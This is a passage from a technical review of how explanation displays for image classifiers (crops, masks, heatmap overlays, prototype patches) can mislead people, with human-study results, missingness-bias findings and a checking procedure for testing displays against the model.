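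The rectangular crop can be misleading even when the activation map is right. Chen and colleagues draw the rectangle around all the pixels in the top 5% of the map, which is about 2,500 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. Suppose these pixels are two spots of background at opposite corners of a 150 × 150 square, with a bird between them. The crop then contains 22,500 pixels, only 11% of which reached the threshold, and mostly shows the bird. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, show a real case in which the map marked irrelevant background but the rectangle included part of the foreground.

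In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people agree with the matches. (Sunnie Kim led this study. Been Kim led the earlier one with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers.) ProtoPNet's full explanation of a bird's species contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. After pilot studies, the researchers showed participants mainly the matches between prototypes and regions of the new photograph. They also tested ProtoTree, which checks for one prototype after another until it reaches a species. Each study had 50 participants from Mechanical Turk.

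People's similarity ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's own scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the study used rank correlations, where a negative value meant agreement, probably because the model's best match had rank 1. The correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in another, both in the direction of agreement, but neither was statistically significant. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what such correlations would give with only ten data points. If there were only ten, the test could easily have missed moderate agreement between people and the model.

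Participants also tended to believe the model. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they judged 73.2% of its correct predictions to be correct, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. In another task, participants tried to pick the correct species from four options, using explanations that left out the species names. When the model had classified the photograph correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing.

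People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps in the same task were right 71.2% of the time. This is weak evidence that overlays work better than crops, because the heatmaps explained a different model and came with a simpler interface. The ProtoPNet studies took participants 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the Grad-CAM studies.

Davoodi and colleagues criticise *HIVE* for using the rectangular patches and for asking for fine-grained ratings, which people may interpret differently. They instead outlined each region in its photograph and showed participants two pairs of regions at a time. Participants chose the pair whose regions were conceptually closer, or answered "both" or "none". The researchers compared ACE with six prototype models on birds, cars, and a mix of cats, dogs and related animals.

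Participants accepted only 43.0% of the matches from the best model, TesNet, and 40.4% of ProtoPNet's. In a separate test, they found 95.2% of TesNet's prototypes meaningful. A bird's beak may be a meaningful prototype, but people will still reject the explanation if the model matches it to a foot. Participants could see the surroundings of every region, so missing context cannot explain why they rejected so many matches.

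ACE came last, with 30.6%, even though Ghorbani and colleagues had found its concepts highly coherent. The display may partly explain the difference. A smooth grey piece of road and a smooth grey piece of wall look alike as crops, but in the full photographs people can tell which is which. If that is common, rows of crops make concepts look more coherent than they are. The two studies also used different classifiers, photographs and questions, so only a test with the same pairs in both formats could show whether the display contributed.

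Scores were much higher on a third task by Davoodi and colleagues. People saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph, ranked by similarity, and guessed which class the model had predicted. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet. But each prototype also had a class number and a confidence score, so participants could ignore the pictures and choose the number with the most support.

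A single patch leaves it unclear whether a prototype represents a colour, a texture or a body part. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that later researchers have tried to solve this by showing several training examples for each prototype. Pardyl and colleagues used this kind of display with 120 people, who saw the patches that most strongly activated a concept alongside a new photograph with four lettered regions. Participants chose the region they thought matched the concept or answered "none of the above". The correct answer was the region where the model located the concept. The table compares *DisParQ* with two other methods, CFM and PIP-Net, on birds, cars and PartImageNet, a more varied collection of objects.

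| Method | All | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| *DisParQ* | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

CFM's overall score is 53% in the paper's main text. People did much better than the 20% to 25% expected from guessing, so they could often learn a pattern from patches and find it in a full photograph. Because all three methods used the same display, the differences in their scores come from the concepts. Even with the best method, people chose the wrong region in nearly a third of cases.

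Participants also rated how consistent each concept looked. On PartImageNet, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings, but they found the right region far more often with *DisParQ* than with the other two. A row of crops can therefore look inconsistent and still be useful, which ratings alone would not have shown.

### How a crop can lead to the wrong conclusion

None of these studies tested what people wrongly infer from each kind of missing information. The following cases are illustrations of what could happen.

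Enlarging a crop can mislead an observer about the object's size. For example, a toy lorry on a carpet might be 60 pixels long in a photograph. If the software enlarges it to 224 pixels and shows it in a row with real lorries, an observer may take it for a full-size vehicle and conclude that the model recognised a traffic scene. The blur might make a careful observer suspicious, but an enlarged crop of a real lorry in the distance would be just as blurred. ACE's two car windows show how a single concept can include objects of different sizes.

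Stretching crops to a square can hide differences in viewpoint. The wheel of a car turned partly away from the camera looks like an ellipse, perhaps 60 pixels wide and 120 tall, and stretching its bounding box to a square turns it into a circle. If the software does this to every wheel in the row, an observer may conclude that the model responds only to wheels seen from the side, when it also responds to wheels seen at an angle. Padding the crops instead would prevent this mistake.

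Without its context, a crop of sky can look like water. Suppose a ship classifier relies on the sky, and someone checking it sees a row of smooth blue crops and concludes that it relies on the sea. They test this with photographs of ships in dry dock, where the sky is still visible. The classifier gets them right, so they wrongly decide that it has no shortcut. Mottaghi and colleagues found that people correctly labelled only 64% of isolated pieces of sky, which makes such confusion plausible but doesn't show how often people would choose water.

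A crop can hide how people and objects are related, even when every detail inside it is clear. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "nurse", and the crop shows a bare hand. An observer may assume the hand is the nurse's, but it could be the patient's. In that case, the model may be relying on the presence of a patient rather than on anything about the nurse. Resizing or stretching the crop cannot show whose hand it is, because the observer needs to see the arm and probably the person attached to it.

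### Why hiding the rest can be useful

The main argument for crops, as for masks, is that observers cannot use the rest of the picture to answer. If people see only a beagle's ear, whether they say "beagle" shows whether the ear contained enough information for them. With an overlay, they could name the dog from the rest of the picture even if the ear was not enough.

A crop tests what people can recognise from the pixels inside the region more strictly than an in-place mask does, because it also removes the region's position in the frame and, if the crop is rectangular, its outline.

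The test is strict only if nothing else on the page supplies the answer. A row of crops under the heading "basketball" can lead people to see jerseys and balls, so Kim, Meister and colleagues left out the names of the predicted classes in their main tests. Neighbouring crops can have a similar effect. A dark curve on its own might be a pipe, a handle or a tyre, but most people would probably call it a tyre if it appeared next to four obvious wheels. Showing crops together helps people find what the examples have in common, but observers should see one crop at a time if the aim is to test whether each region is recognisable by itself.

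Crops also leave out little that matters when the model's output depends little on position and arrangement. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this by scattering examples of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image, making 100 such images for each class. For 20 classes, the classifier labelled more than 80% of the images correctly. Scattered pieces of zebra skin were enough for "zebra", and basketball jerseys were enough for "basketball". For classes like these, a row of crops shows most of what the classifier needs. Accuracy was lower for other classes, where a crop may leave out an arrangement or a background that the classifier relied on.

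## Checking that the display matches what the model used

A picture can be clear to people and still misrepresent the model. A mask or crop suggests that one region was enough, but the classifier computed its answer from the whole photograph. The most direct check is to run the classifier on the picture that people will see. This check showed the difference between people and the classifier on Müller and colleagues' indoor scenes.

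### Feeding the display back to the model

Suppose a classifier gives the photograph of the kitchen table a score of 0.92 for "bottle", and the explanation marks the bottle. We can test whether the marked region is enough for that answer by running the classifier with only the bottle visible, and whether the answer depends on the region by running it with only the bottle hidden. The two scores can combine in four ways, shown here with invented numbers.

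| Only the region visible | Only the region hidden | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.10 | The region is enough, and nothing else replaces it |
| 0.88 | 0.85 | The region is enough, but so is the rest |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | The classifier needs the region and its surroundings together |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | The region matters little |

Raw scores are safer to compare than probabilities, which barely change near 1. When the raw score in a two-class model falls from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 99.97% to 98.2%.

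A crop also needs to be compared with an in-place mask, because the crop changes the object's size and position as well as hiding the context. If the bottle scores 0.85 when masked in place but 0.30 as a stretched crop, the missing context cannot explain the difference, because both versions hide the kitchen.

The scores also need a baseline, since hiding any part of a photograph may lower them. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) set one for a detector of AI-generated photographs. They accept a saliency map only if deleting what it highlights changes the detector's score more than deleting what a trivial map highlights. Their trivial maps are made without using the detector and consist of random noise, a blob in the centre or the edges in the image.

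Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps with random noise. Twelve beat noise on photographs with a local AI edit, and eight did on fully generated images. No variant of Grad-CAM beat noise on either. With an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat noise. A failed check can therefore mean that the model hardly responds to the image, regardless of how good the map is. Kuturin and colleagues also stress that a map can pass the test without being a faithful explanation.

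### Fills that change the model's answer

A masked picture may score low because of what fills the masked area. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered 16 × 16 pixel patches of photographs with black and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. The network answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" more often. It labelled a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Once black covered a quarter of the image, most of the network's wrong answers were unrelated to the photograph.

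The researchers call this missingness bias. Average and random colours caused similar problems. Blurring caused milder ones, but people could still roughly make out what the blurred photographs showed.

The bias can also affect which region an explanation marks. LIME scores patches by covering them with a fill colour, and Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches from different colours agreed barely more than randomly chosen patches would.

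Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a way to hide pixels from such a network without a fixed fill. Their method, layer masking, carries the mask through the network along with the image:

1. Before each filter slides across the image, the software extends the visible region outwards with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filter does not meet an artificial edge.
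2. After the filter has run, the software keeps every result that depended on at least one visible value and sets the others to zero.
3. Near the end, where the network averages over the whole grid, the software averages over the visible part only.

They hid growing shares of each photograph and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which would be 1 if ResNet-50 were always right.

| Method | Random patches first | Most important first | Least important first |
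|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey fill | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

Covering random patches in black or grey lowered accuracy more than covering the most important ones. The loss of useful content can't explain this on its own. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that scattered squares look more like a maze than one solid area does. With layer masking, hiding the most important patches lowered accuracy more, as expected.

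Vision transformers make this simpler because the hidden parts of the image need no fill. These models cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and then exchange information between the tokens. Software can drop the hidden patches' tokens before this exchange. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches has 196 tokens, and a mask that keeps 5% of them would leave about ten. Jain and colleagues found that a small transformer tested this way usually kept its answer or gave a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

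More recent results on medical images are less reassuring. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a larger transformer, ViT-B16, to detect tumours in brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant patches could change its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer with and without masking:

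bias = sum over classes of q × ln(q / p)

Here p is a class's share of the answers on complete images, and q is its share on masked ones. If a model answers "tumour" for 50% of the complete scans but 20% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. If masking leaves the shares unchanged, the bias is 0.

| Treatment of the hidden patches in brain scans | Bias |
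|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.170 |
| Making the transformer ignore them | 0.150 |
| Average colour | 0.097 |
| Black fill, with a linear correction of the output scores | 0.009 |
| Black fill, after retraining on masked images | 0.0007 |

Ignoring the hidden patches barely helped here, so using a transformer does not guarantee a reliable test. Retraining worked best, but it produces a different network from the one people wanted explained. The linear correction leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its final scores. It learns the adjustment from pairs of complete and masked images.

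### Outlines that reveal the class

Even with a harmless fill, the shape of the mask remains and can reveal the image's class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on masks alone to predict which of ten classes each image belonged to. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. With masks from one saliency method, the network got almost 80% right, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

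Their simplest example is a task in which a model decides whether an object is on the left or the right. If a saliency method marks the object correctly and the software covers it, the position of the cover gives the answer. They separate the two sources of information with this identity:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information that the masked picture x′ carries about the class C. The right side combines the information about C in the picture once the mask M is known, the information about C in the mask itself, and a correction. If the fill is a colour that appears nowhere else, a network can reconstruct the mask perfectly from the picture, so the correction is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

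This experiment shows that a new network can learn to use information in masks, but not that an existing classifier does so. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested that with a trained ResNet-50. They covered the object in each photograph, then cut the cover into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged cover had the same area and colour but no longer the object's shape. The results indicated that the network partly used the shape of a black or grey cover to identify hidden sunglasses and obelisks. The cover's colour could also cause errors. When the cover was black, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse. Training with grey patches made a network much less sensitive to grey, but for some classes it still relied on the cover's shape.

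Rong and colleagues make the mask harder to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for each of the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves for all the missing pixels together, then adds a little noise.

The new fill also made evaluations of saliency methods more consistent. Researchers can rank these methods by removing either the most or the least important pixels first, and the two orders should give similar rankings. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill and 0.61 with the averaged fill. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies this pixel-removal test to three ImageNet classifiers.

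Stripes or vivid purple make a mask obvious to people, but they also make it easy for a network to detect. A careful check may therefore need two images with the same region visible, one for people and one for the model.

### Patches drawn in the wrong place

The usual software shows what activated a prototype or concept unit by enlarging a coarse grid of its responses to the size of the photograph, then cropping the photograph where the response is strongest. This assumes that each cell of the grid responded only to the pixels beneath it, but in a deep network a single cell can depend on the entire image.

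Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They compared the usual enlargement with methods, such as Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), that trace a prototype's similarity score back through the network to individual pixels. They deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured how far the similarity score fell at its original location.

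In one example, deleting the pixels chosen by enlargement had almost no effect, while deleting the 0.5% of the image chosen by PRP cut the score to 2% of its original value. Across ProtoTree's bird prototypes, enlargement scored 196 and PRP scored 153 on a scale where 200 means that deletion had no effect.

The misplaced patches made the model look biased. The table shows how many patches appeared to be background, meaning less than 5% of their highest-ranked pixels fell on the bird.

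| Model | Method | Prototypes | Patches in test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | Enlargement | 35.4% | 51.9% |
| ProtoTree | PRP | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50) | Enlargement | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50) | PRP | 1.3% | 8.0% |

An observer could have concluded from the usual display that ProtoTree compares branches in the background, when it was also using the bird. The difference was small for ProtoPNet, which received photographs already cropped to the bird, leaving less background for a patch to cover. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work on the opposite error, in which ProtoPNet's imprecise patches hid a model's reliance on an irrelevant mark in the images.

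The deletions also indicate how large a patch should be. With PRP, the average similarity for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 fell below a fifth of its original value after less than 2% of the image was deleted. For ProtoTree, the same drop required deleting about 7%. One cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers about 2% of the image, so a one-cell patch would be too small for ProtoTree even in the right place.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) introduced a standard test for this problem. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) applied the test to a transformer with prototypes, which did about as well as convolutional models but still had the problem.

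Transformers exchange information between distant patches from the start, so positions in their later layers are hard to interpret. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, examined features inside CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The patch where a feature was most active often did not cause the activity. One feature that seemed to represent an open mouth also depended on the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" described it better. The researchers confirmed the patches they had identified as causes by inserting them into an image and checking whether the feature became active.

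A follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), describes a feature labelled "Despair" that peaked on irrelevant background, although the evidence for it was a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. A crop around the peak would have shown only background. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports a broader failure, in which ViT-B/16's concept maps behaved more like general saliency maps than evidence for separate parts, so crops made from them could show much the same thing under several concept names.

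### Grey fill, rescaled crops and layer masking compared

Concept methods such as ACE also run image segments through the network, and their importance scores depend on how they feed those segments in. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) uses a segmentation program to outline parts of photographs and an adapted form of layer masking to give each part to a ResNet-50. It tests whether the resulting concept scores reflect what the network relies on, and also includes a study with people.

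The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* compares three ways to prepare the segments: grey fill with the segment at its original size and position, a crop rescaled to the input size with grey around the segment, and layer masking. For ten ImageNet classes, the researchers measured the network's accuracy as they deleted concepts from photographs in order of importance, and again as they added concepts back in the same order. If the importance scores are faithful, accuracy should change sharply with the first few concepts. Grey fill and rescaled crops performed about equally well, and layer masking did better than both.

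In Grobrügge and colleagues' comparison, grey fill at the original scale performed about as well as the rescaled crop, although only the crop changed size and proportions. Layer masking beat grey fill even though both kept the original scale, which suggests that the problem is the fill and its edges. These results do not directly show that scale and proportions play a significant role or that distorting them harms explanations, as the paper concludes.

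An indirect argument supports their conclusion. When a small segment is shown at its original scale, the network's input is almost entirely grey, while a crop contains much less grey. If grey does harm, the crop should have done better, unless the distortion cancelled the benefit. This is plausible, but it assumes that the harm grows with the amount of grey. Applying layer masking to rescaled crops would test the effect of scale without that assumption.

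Some of the advantage of layer masking may also come from extra context. Grobrügge and colleagues start masking only after the first layer, to preserve the outlines of small objects such as tyres. That layer's filters are 7 × 7 pixels, so a narrow band of the surroundings enters the calculation.

### Confident answers from unreadable pixels

A region that people cannot recognise may still be enough for the model to classify a picture. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched CIFAR-10 pictures for such regions. They repeatedly hid the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% of each 32 × 32 picture was left, or about 51 scattered pixels.

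| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Full picture | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| People | About 94% | 19.2% | Not tested |

Although the networks had trained on full pictures, they lost almost no accuracy on the selected pixels, while people did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Only four people took part, they judged 100 pictures that the networks had classified correctly and confidently, and the figure for full pictures comes from someone else's earlier test. But the gap is far too large for these limitations to explain.

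The researchers call it overinterpretation when a model finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They found it in larger photographs too. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, needed on average only 9% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, those pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table.

Carter and colleagues argue that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained only on such pixels reached 92% to 95% accuracy. The findings of Rong and colleagues suggest that the new networks may instead have learned the class from the positions of the surviving pixels. Those positions may have encoded the class that the first network predicted, because the selection was based on that prediction. Networks trained on full pictures were only 26% to 29% accurate on pixels selected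 for a different network, which suggests that much of the pattern was specific to one model.

Overinterpretation also limits what feeding a display back to the model can prove. A high score shows that the displayed region is enough to produce the answer, but doesn't show that the model used that region in the full photograph. A search through enough combinations of pixels may find one that produces a confident answer even if the model relied on something else. Replacing an unreadable region with a more sensible-looking one would also be a mistake, because the unreadable pixels may be the more accurate explanation.

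### A short checking procedure

1. Record the model's raw score for the full image. For a concept or prototype, record the activity of that unit instead of the class score.
2. Run the model on the exact picture that observers will see. Then run it with the same region visible but a different fill, such as averaged neighbours. With a transformer, also try dropping the hidden patches. If the scores differ widely, the fill is affecting the result.
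3. Hide the region and leave the rest of the image visible, to find out whether the answer depends on it.
4. Repeat both tests with control regions of the same area, one random and one in the centre. If the mask follows an object's edge, also test the silhouette filled with a flat colour.
5. For a crop, run the same region at its original size and position, to separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of lost context.
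6. For a concept or prototype patch, delete the patch and measure the unit's activity again. If it barely changes, trace the activity back to the pixels and redraw the patch.
7. Repeat the checks on a varied set of images, including some that the model gets wrong, and print the scores beside each display. "Full image 0.92, region alone 0.15" warns observers that the visible part was not enough.

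## Choosing and combining formats for the question asked

A score beside a display can show that a region was not enough for the model, but observers still need a picture suited to their question. They need to see the rest of the photograph to find out whether a classifier relied on a white square in the corner, but the rest should be hidden when they are judging whether a patch of fur is recognisable by itself.

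### Where the model looked and what it found there

An overlay is the best choice for showing which parts of an image a model relied on, but it seldom shows what the model detected there. In an example from *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, the heatmap for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, is strongest around the black eye and red stripe on its head. Observers cannot tell from the heatmap whether the model used the colour, the shape or both.

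The researchers then looked at regions of other photographs that served as examples for individual units of the network. One unit's examples were all red, another's contained only black or brown eyes, and others showed dots like those on the bird's body. The dots contributed most to the prediction, although the heatmap had drawn attention to the head. Such examples suit "what" questions because the unit probably responds to whatever the otherwise different photographs share.

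If the question is whether a region would be enough by itself, the display has to hide everything else. An in-place mask is better when the region's size or position in the frame might matter, and a crop when the region would otherwise be too small to read.

A model's reliance on the background is harder to show with one format. The students in the husky test had seen the whole photographs, but someone who hadn't might have mistaken the snow left visible by the mask for a white wall. It is safer to show overlays on several photographs, including some where the object has an unusual background, and to print the model's score with the object hidden.

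### Distance and direction have no pixels of their own

The danger to someone near a railway depends on how far they are from the track and which way they are heading. A saliency map can colour the person and the rail, but neither set of pixels contains the distance between them. Observers can see that distance in an overlay, though they cannot tell whether the model used it, and a tight crop of the person removes it from view.

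A wider crop can distort the distance. Suppose a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the nearest rail is 300 pixels away. The smallest box that includes the person and reaches the rail is 340 × 100 pixels. If the software stretches it to 224 × 224, the person becomes 224 pixels tall and the gap shrinks to 198. The gap goes from three times the person's height to less than their height, so a person at a safe distance appears close to the track. Padding the box to a square before resizing preserves the ratio but leaves the person only 26 pixels wide and 66 tall.

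Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how people judge explanations that keep or lose such a relation. Thirty-three people without railway expertise evaluated a simulated AI that labelled photographs of people near tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. They first saw the photograph with the AI's answer and said whether the answer was correct. The next screen showed two panels:

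- On the left was the full photograph, with a red-to-blue heatmap over the relevant people. Participants could switch the heatmap off.
- On the right were five snippets from other photographs, which supposedly showed what the AI had seen in the highlighted area. Each snippet zoomed in on the relevant parts, usually a person and the tracks.

Participants then rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100. Each participant saw 60 photographs, and the snippets matched the photographs in five ways. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, for example, the "wrong relation" snippets showed people walking on, beside, across or away from the tracks.

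| Snippets | Relation to the tracks | Action | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Same as in the photograph | Same | 62.8 |
| Generalising | Same | Varied | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | Same | One wrong action in all five | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | Varied | Same | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | None | Varied; only a detail such as clothing matched | 31.9 |

All these ratings differed significantly except those for generalising and wrong-action snippets. Participants clearly noticed when the relation was inconsistent. When asked to name what the AI had seen, they mentioned the relation to the tracks unprompted in 94% of their labels for precise snippets, but the action in only 56%.

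They could do this because the snippets included the tracks. The heatmap covered only the people, so cropping the photographs to the highlighted region would have removed the relation that mattered most. Observers might also have blamed the model for the designer's crop. Some participants complained that irrelevant snippets contained no tracks, which was a fair criticism of this simulated AI. With a real model and a tight crop, the same complaint could be wrong, because the model might have used tracks that the crop cut off.

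Participants rated generalising snippets no higher than snippets with a consistently wrong action. Müller had expected them to rate generalising snippets as highly as precise ones, since a model that recognises "being on the tracks" whatever the person is doing should work better in new situations. Participants may not have noticed the actions, or they may have assumed that an AI choosing similar pictures should choose the most similar ones. The second explanation fits their comments, which often criticised snippets for being imprecise but never for being too precise.

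The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the AI's answer. When the AI called a scene dangerous, precise snippets averaged 90.8 among participants who agreed and 40.7 among those who disagreed. A low rating can therefore reflect disagreement with the answer as well as a poor explanation.

### Why a repeated background drew no objection

If people want the closest possible match, they may also approve of a model that relies on something irrelevant. Müller and Klausing (2026) tested this in *When more precision is worse*, with 59 new participants and a different display. The rating screen showed the classified photograph, the AI's answer and a column of five concept images, all whole scenes with no heatmap and no cropping around the person. Participants could see the distance, direction and background in every picture, but nothing marked which of these mattered,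 so they had to work it out from what the five pictures had in common.

The person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, their action, and the background could each be "same", meaning all five pictures matched the classified photograph, or "varied", meaning only two or three did. Each participant rated 128 combinations of pictures and answers.

| Feature | Rating when the same | Rating when varied | Difference |
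|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4, not significant |

Repeating the background made almost no difference to the ratings. It should have lowered them, because a repeated background suggests that the AI used the scenery to decide about danger and might fail elsewhere. For 40 of the 59 participants, the average ratings for repeated and varied backgrounds differed by less than five points. Of the rest, 14 preferred repeated backgrounds and five preferred varied ones.

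Müller and Klausing suspect that participants answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have judged whether each feature mattered to danger instead of whether the AI had used it. The background was irrelevant to danger, so they ignored it, although that irrelevance should have made its repetition suspicious.

Participants sometimes preferred a repeated background, so indifference does not explain all the results. They preferred it when the distance varied, and most clearly when the direction varied too and only the action stayed the same. In these cases the AI appeared to use the background instead of the features that mattered, and people rated it higher for doing so. They may have wanted at least something to match. Or they may have read the pictures like an explanation from a person, who might hold unimportant details constant to draw attention to a difference.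 The researchers call this idea highly speculative.

A general warning in the instruction video did not prevent the problem. The video had explained that if the concept images for a dog were too similar, it would be doubtful whether the AI could recognise other dogs. The repetition was also easier to spot than it would usually be in practice, where the pictures might share a countryside setting or sunny weather without repeating an exact scene.

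Observers would also need to know how common a background is in the data. If 90% of the photographs have the same background, five chosen at random will all share it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If 20% have it, this will happen about 0.03% of the time. A caption such as "all five show this background; 20% of the dataset does" would make the repetition much easier to interpret.

Designers could also separate the two judgements by asking observers first to list what the five pictures share, and then to say whether the model should rely on each item. The most direct evidence about a relation is a pair of pictures that differ only in that relation. If the danger score is 0.90 with the person half a metre from the track and 0.88 with the same person five metres away, the model hardly uses distance in that scene. Neither study tested these remedies.

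### Adding a map to a row of crops

The railway studies did not compare concept images with and without a map. Fel and colleagues did so for CRAFT. One group saw only the crops, while another also saw maps of where each concept appeared in individual photographs. Both groups then took a prediction test.

The test had three parts. In the first, the model distinguished huskies from wolves and had a bias that people were meant to find. In the second, it sorted leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart. In the third, it distinguished kit foxes from red foxes and made mistakes that were hard to understand. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions.

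| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE crops | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT crops only (CRAFTCO) | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT crops and concept maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Adding maps raised accuracy by about ten points for huskies and wolves, by 1.5 points for leaves, and not at all for foxes. One plausible reason is that the husky question was partly about location. Crops can show that snow matters, and a map shows that the snow is behind the animal. With leaves, the maps seemed to help people learn sooner. In the first session, people with maps were right 86.2% of the time, compared with 78.8% for those without, but by the third session the group without maps was ahead, 89.4% to 85.5%.

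On the fox images, people did worse with either CRAFT display than with no explanation. Adding a second panel cannot make an explanation useful if it lacks the information observers need.

### Masked examples beside a heatmap

Concept relevance propagation, the method behind the northern flicker example, also combines "where" and "what". It traces how much one unit of the network contributed to an answer and draws a separate heatmap for that unit. It shows the heatmap beside reference images from the dataset in which the same unit mattered most, with the irrelevant parts masked.

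The researchers tested this display with two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. For each type of explanation, they recruited 25 people on Mechanical Turk and asked them whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Noticed the influence when there was one | Correctly said there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps with masked reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
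| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The combined display gave the best results, but participants rated it the least clear of the five explanations in the study, so designers who relied on those ratings would not have chosen it. People who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did little better than guessing.

The study does not show how much the reference images contributed, because the methods also computed their heatmaps differently. Participants knew about the border in advance, so they had to confirm or reject a suspicion, which is easier than discovering a fault.

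### Showing a feature that is absent

A classification sometimes depends on the absence of a feature, which highlighting a photograph can't show. For example, under one rule in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs.

For each feature that the rule requires, FLUENT, the system described there, uses its patch-covering test to find the most important patch of the original photograph and blacks out everything else. For each feature that must be absent, it picks the photograph most similar to the original from a set that contain the feature, and highlights the feature there in the same way.

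The display needs clear captions, because an observer who sees a highlighted fuzzy body may assume that the original bee has one. A caption such as "Not present in this bee; shown here on another" would prevent that. Rules that require either of two features need similar care, because FLUENT highlights a patch for both features even when only one is present.

FLUENT's rules interpret the predicted features in experts' terms but do not show how the classifier reached its answer. They can also be wrong when the classifier is right. With one network, the classifier labelled 99.7% of the bee photographs correctly, but FLUENT chose the expected rule for only 85.8% of them, with an average confidence of 0.967. The researchers have not yet tested the display with people, so it is unknown whether the highlighted examples help.

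### Letting observers choose what to see

Observers who control the display don't have to see everything at once. *Interactivity x Explainability* compared static mock-ups with three kinds of interaction, each applied to heatmap, concept and prototype explanations of bird identification. The 24 participants had varying knowledge of birds and machine learning, and each tried all 12 combinations.

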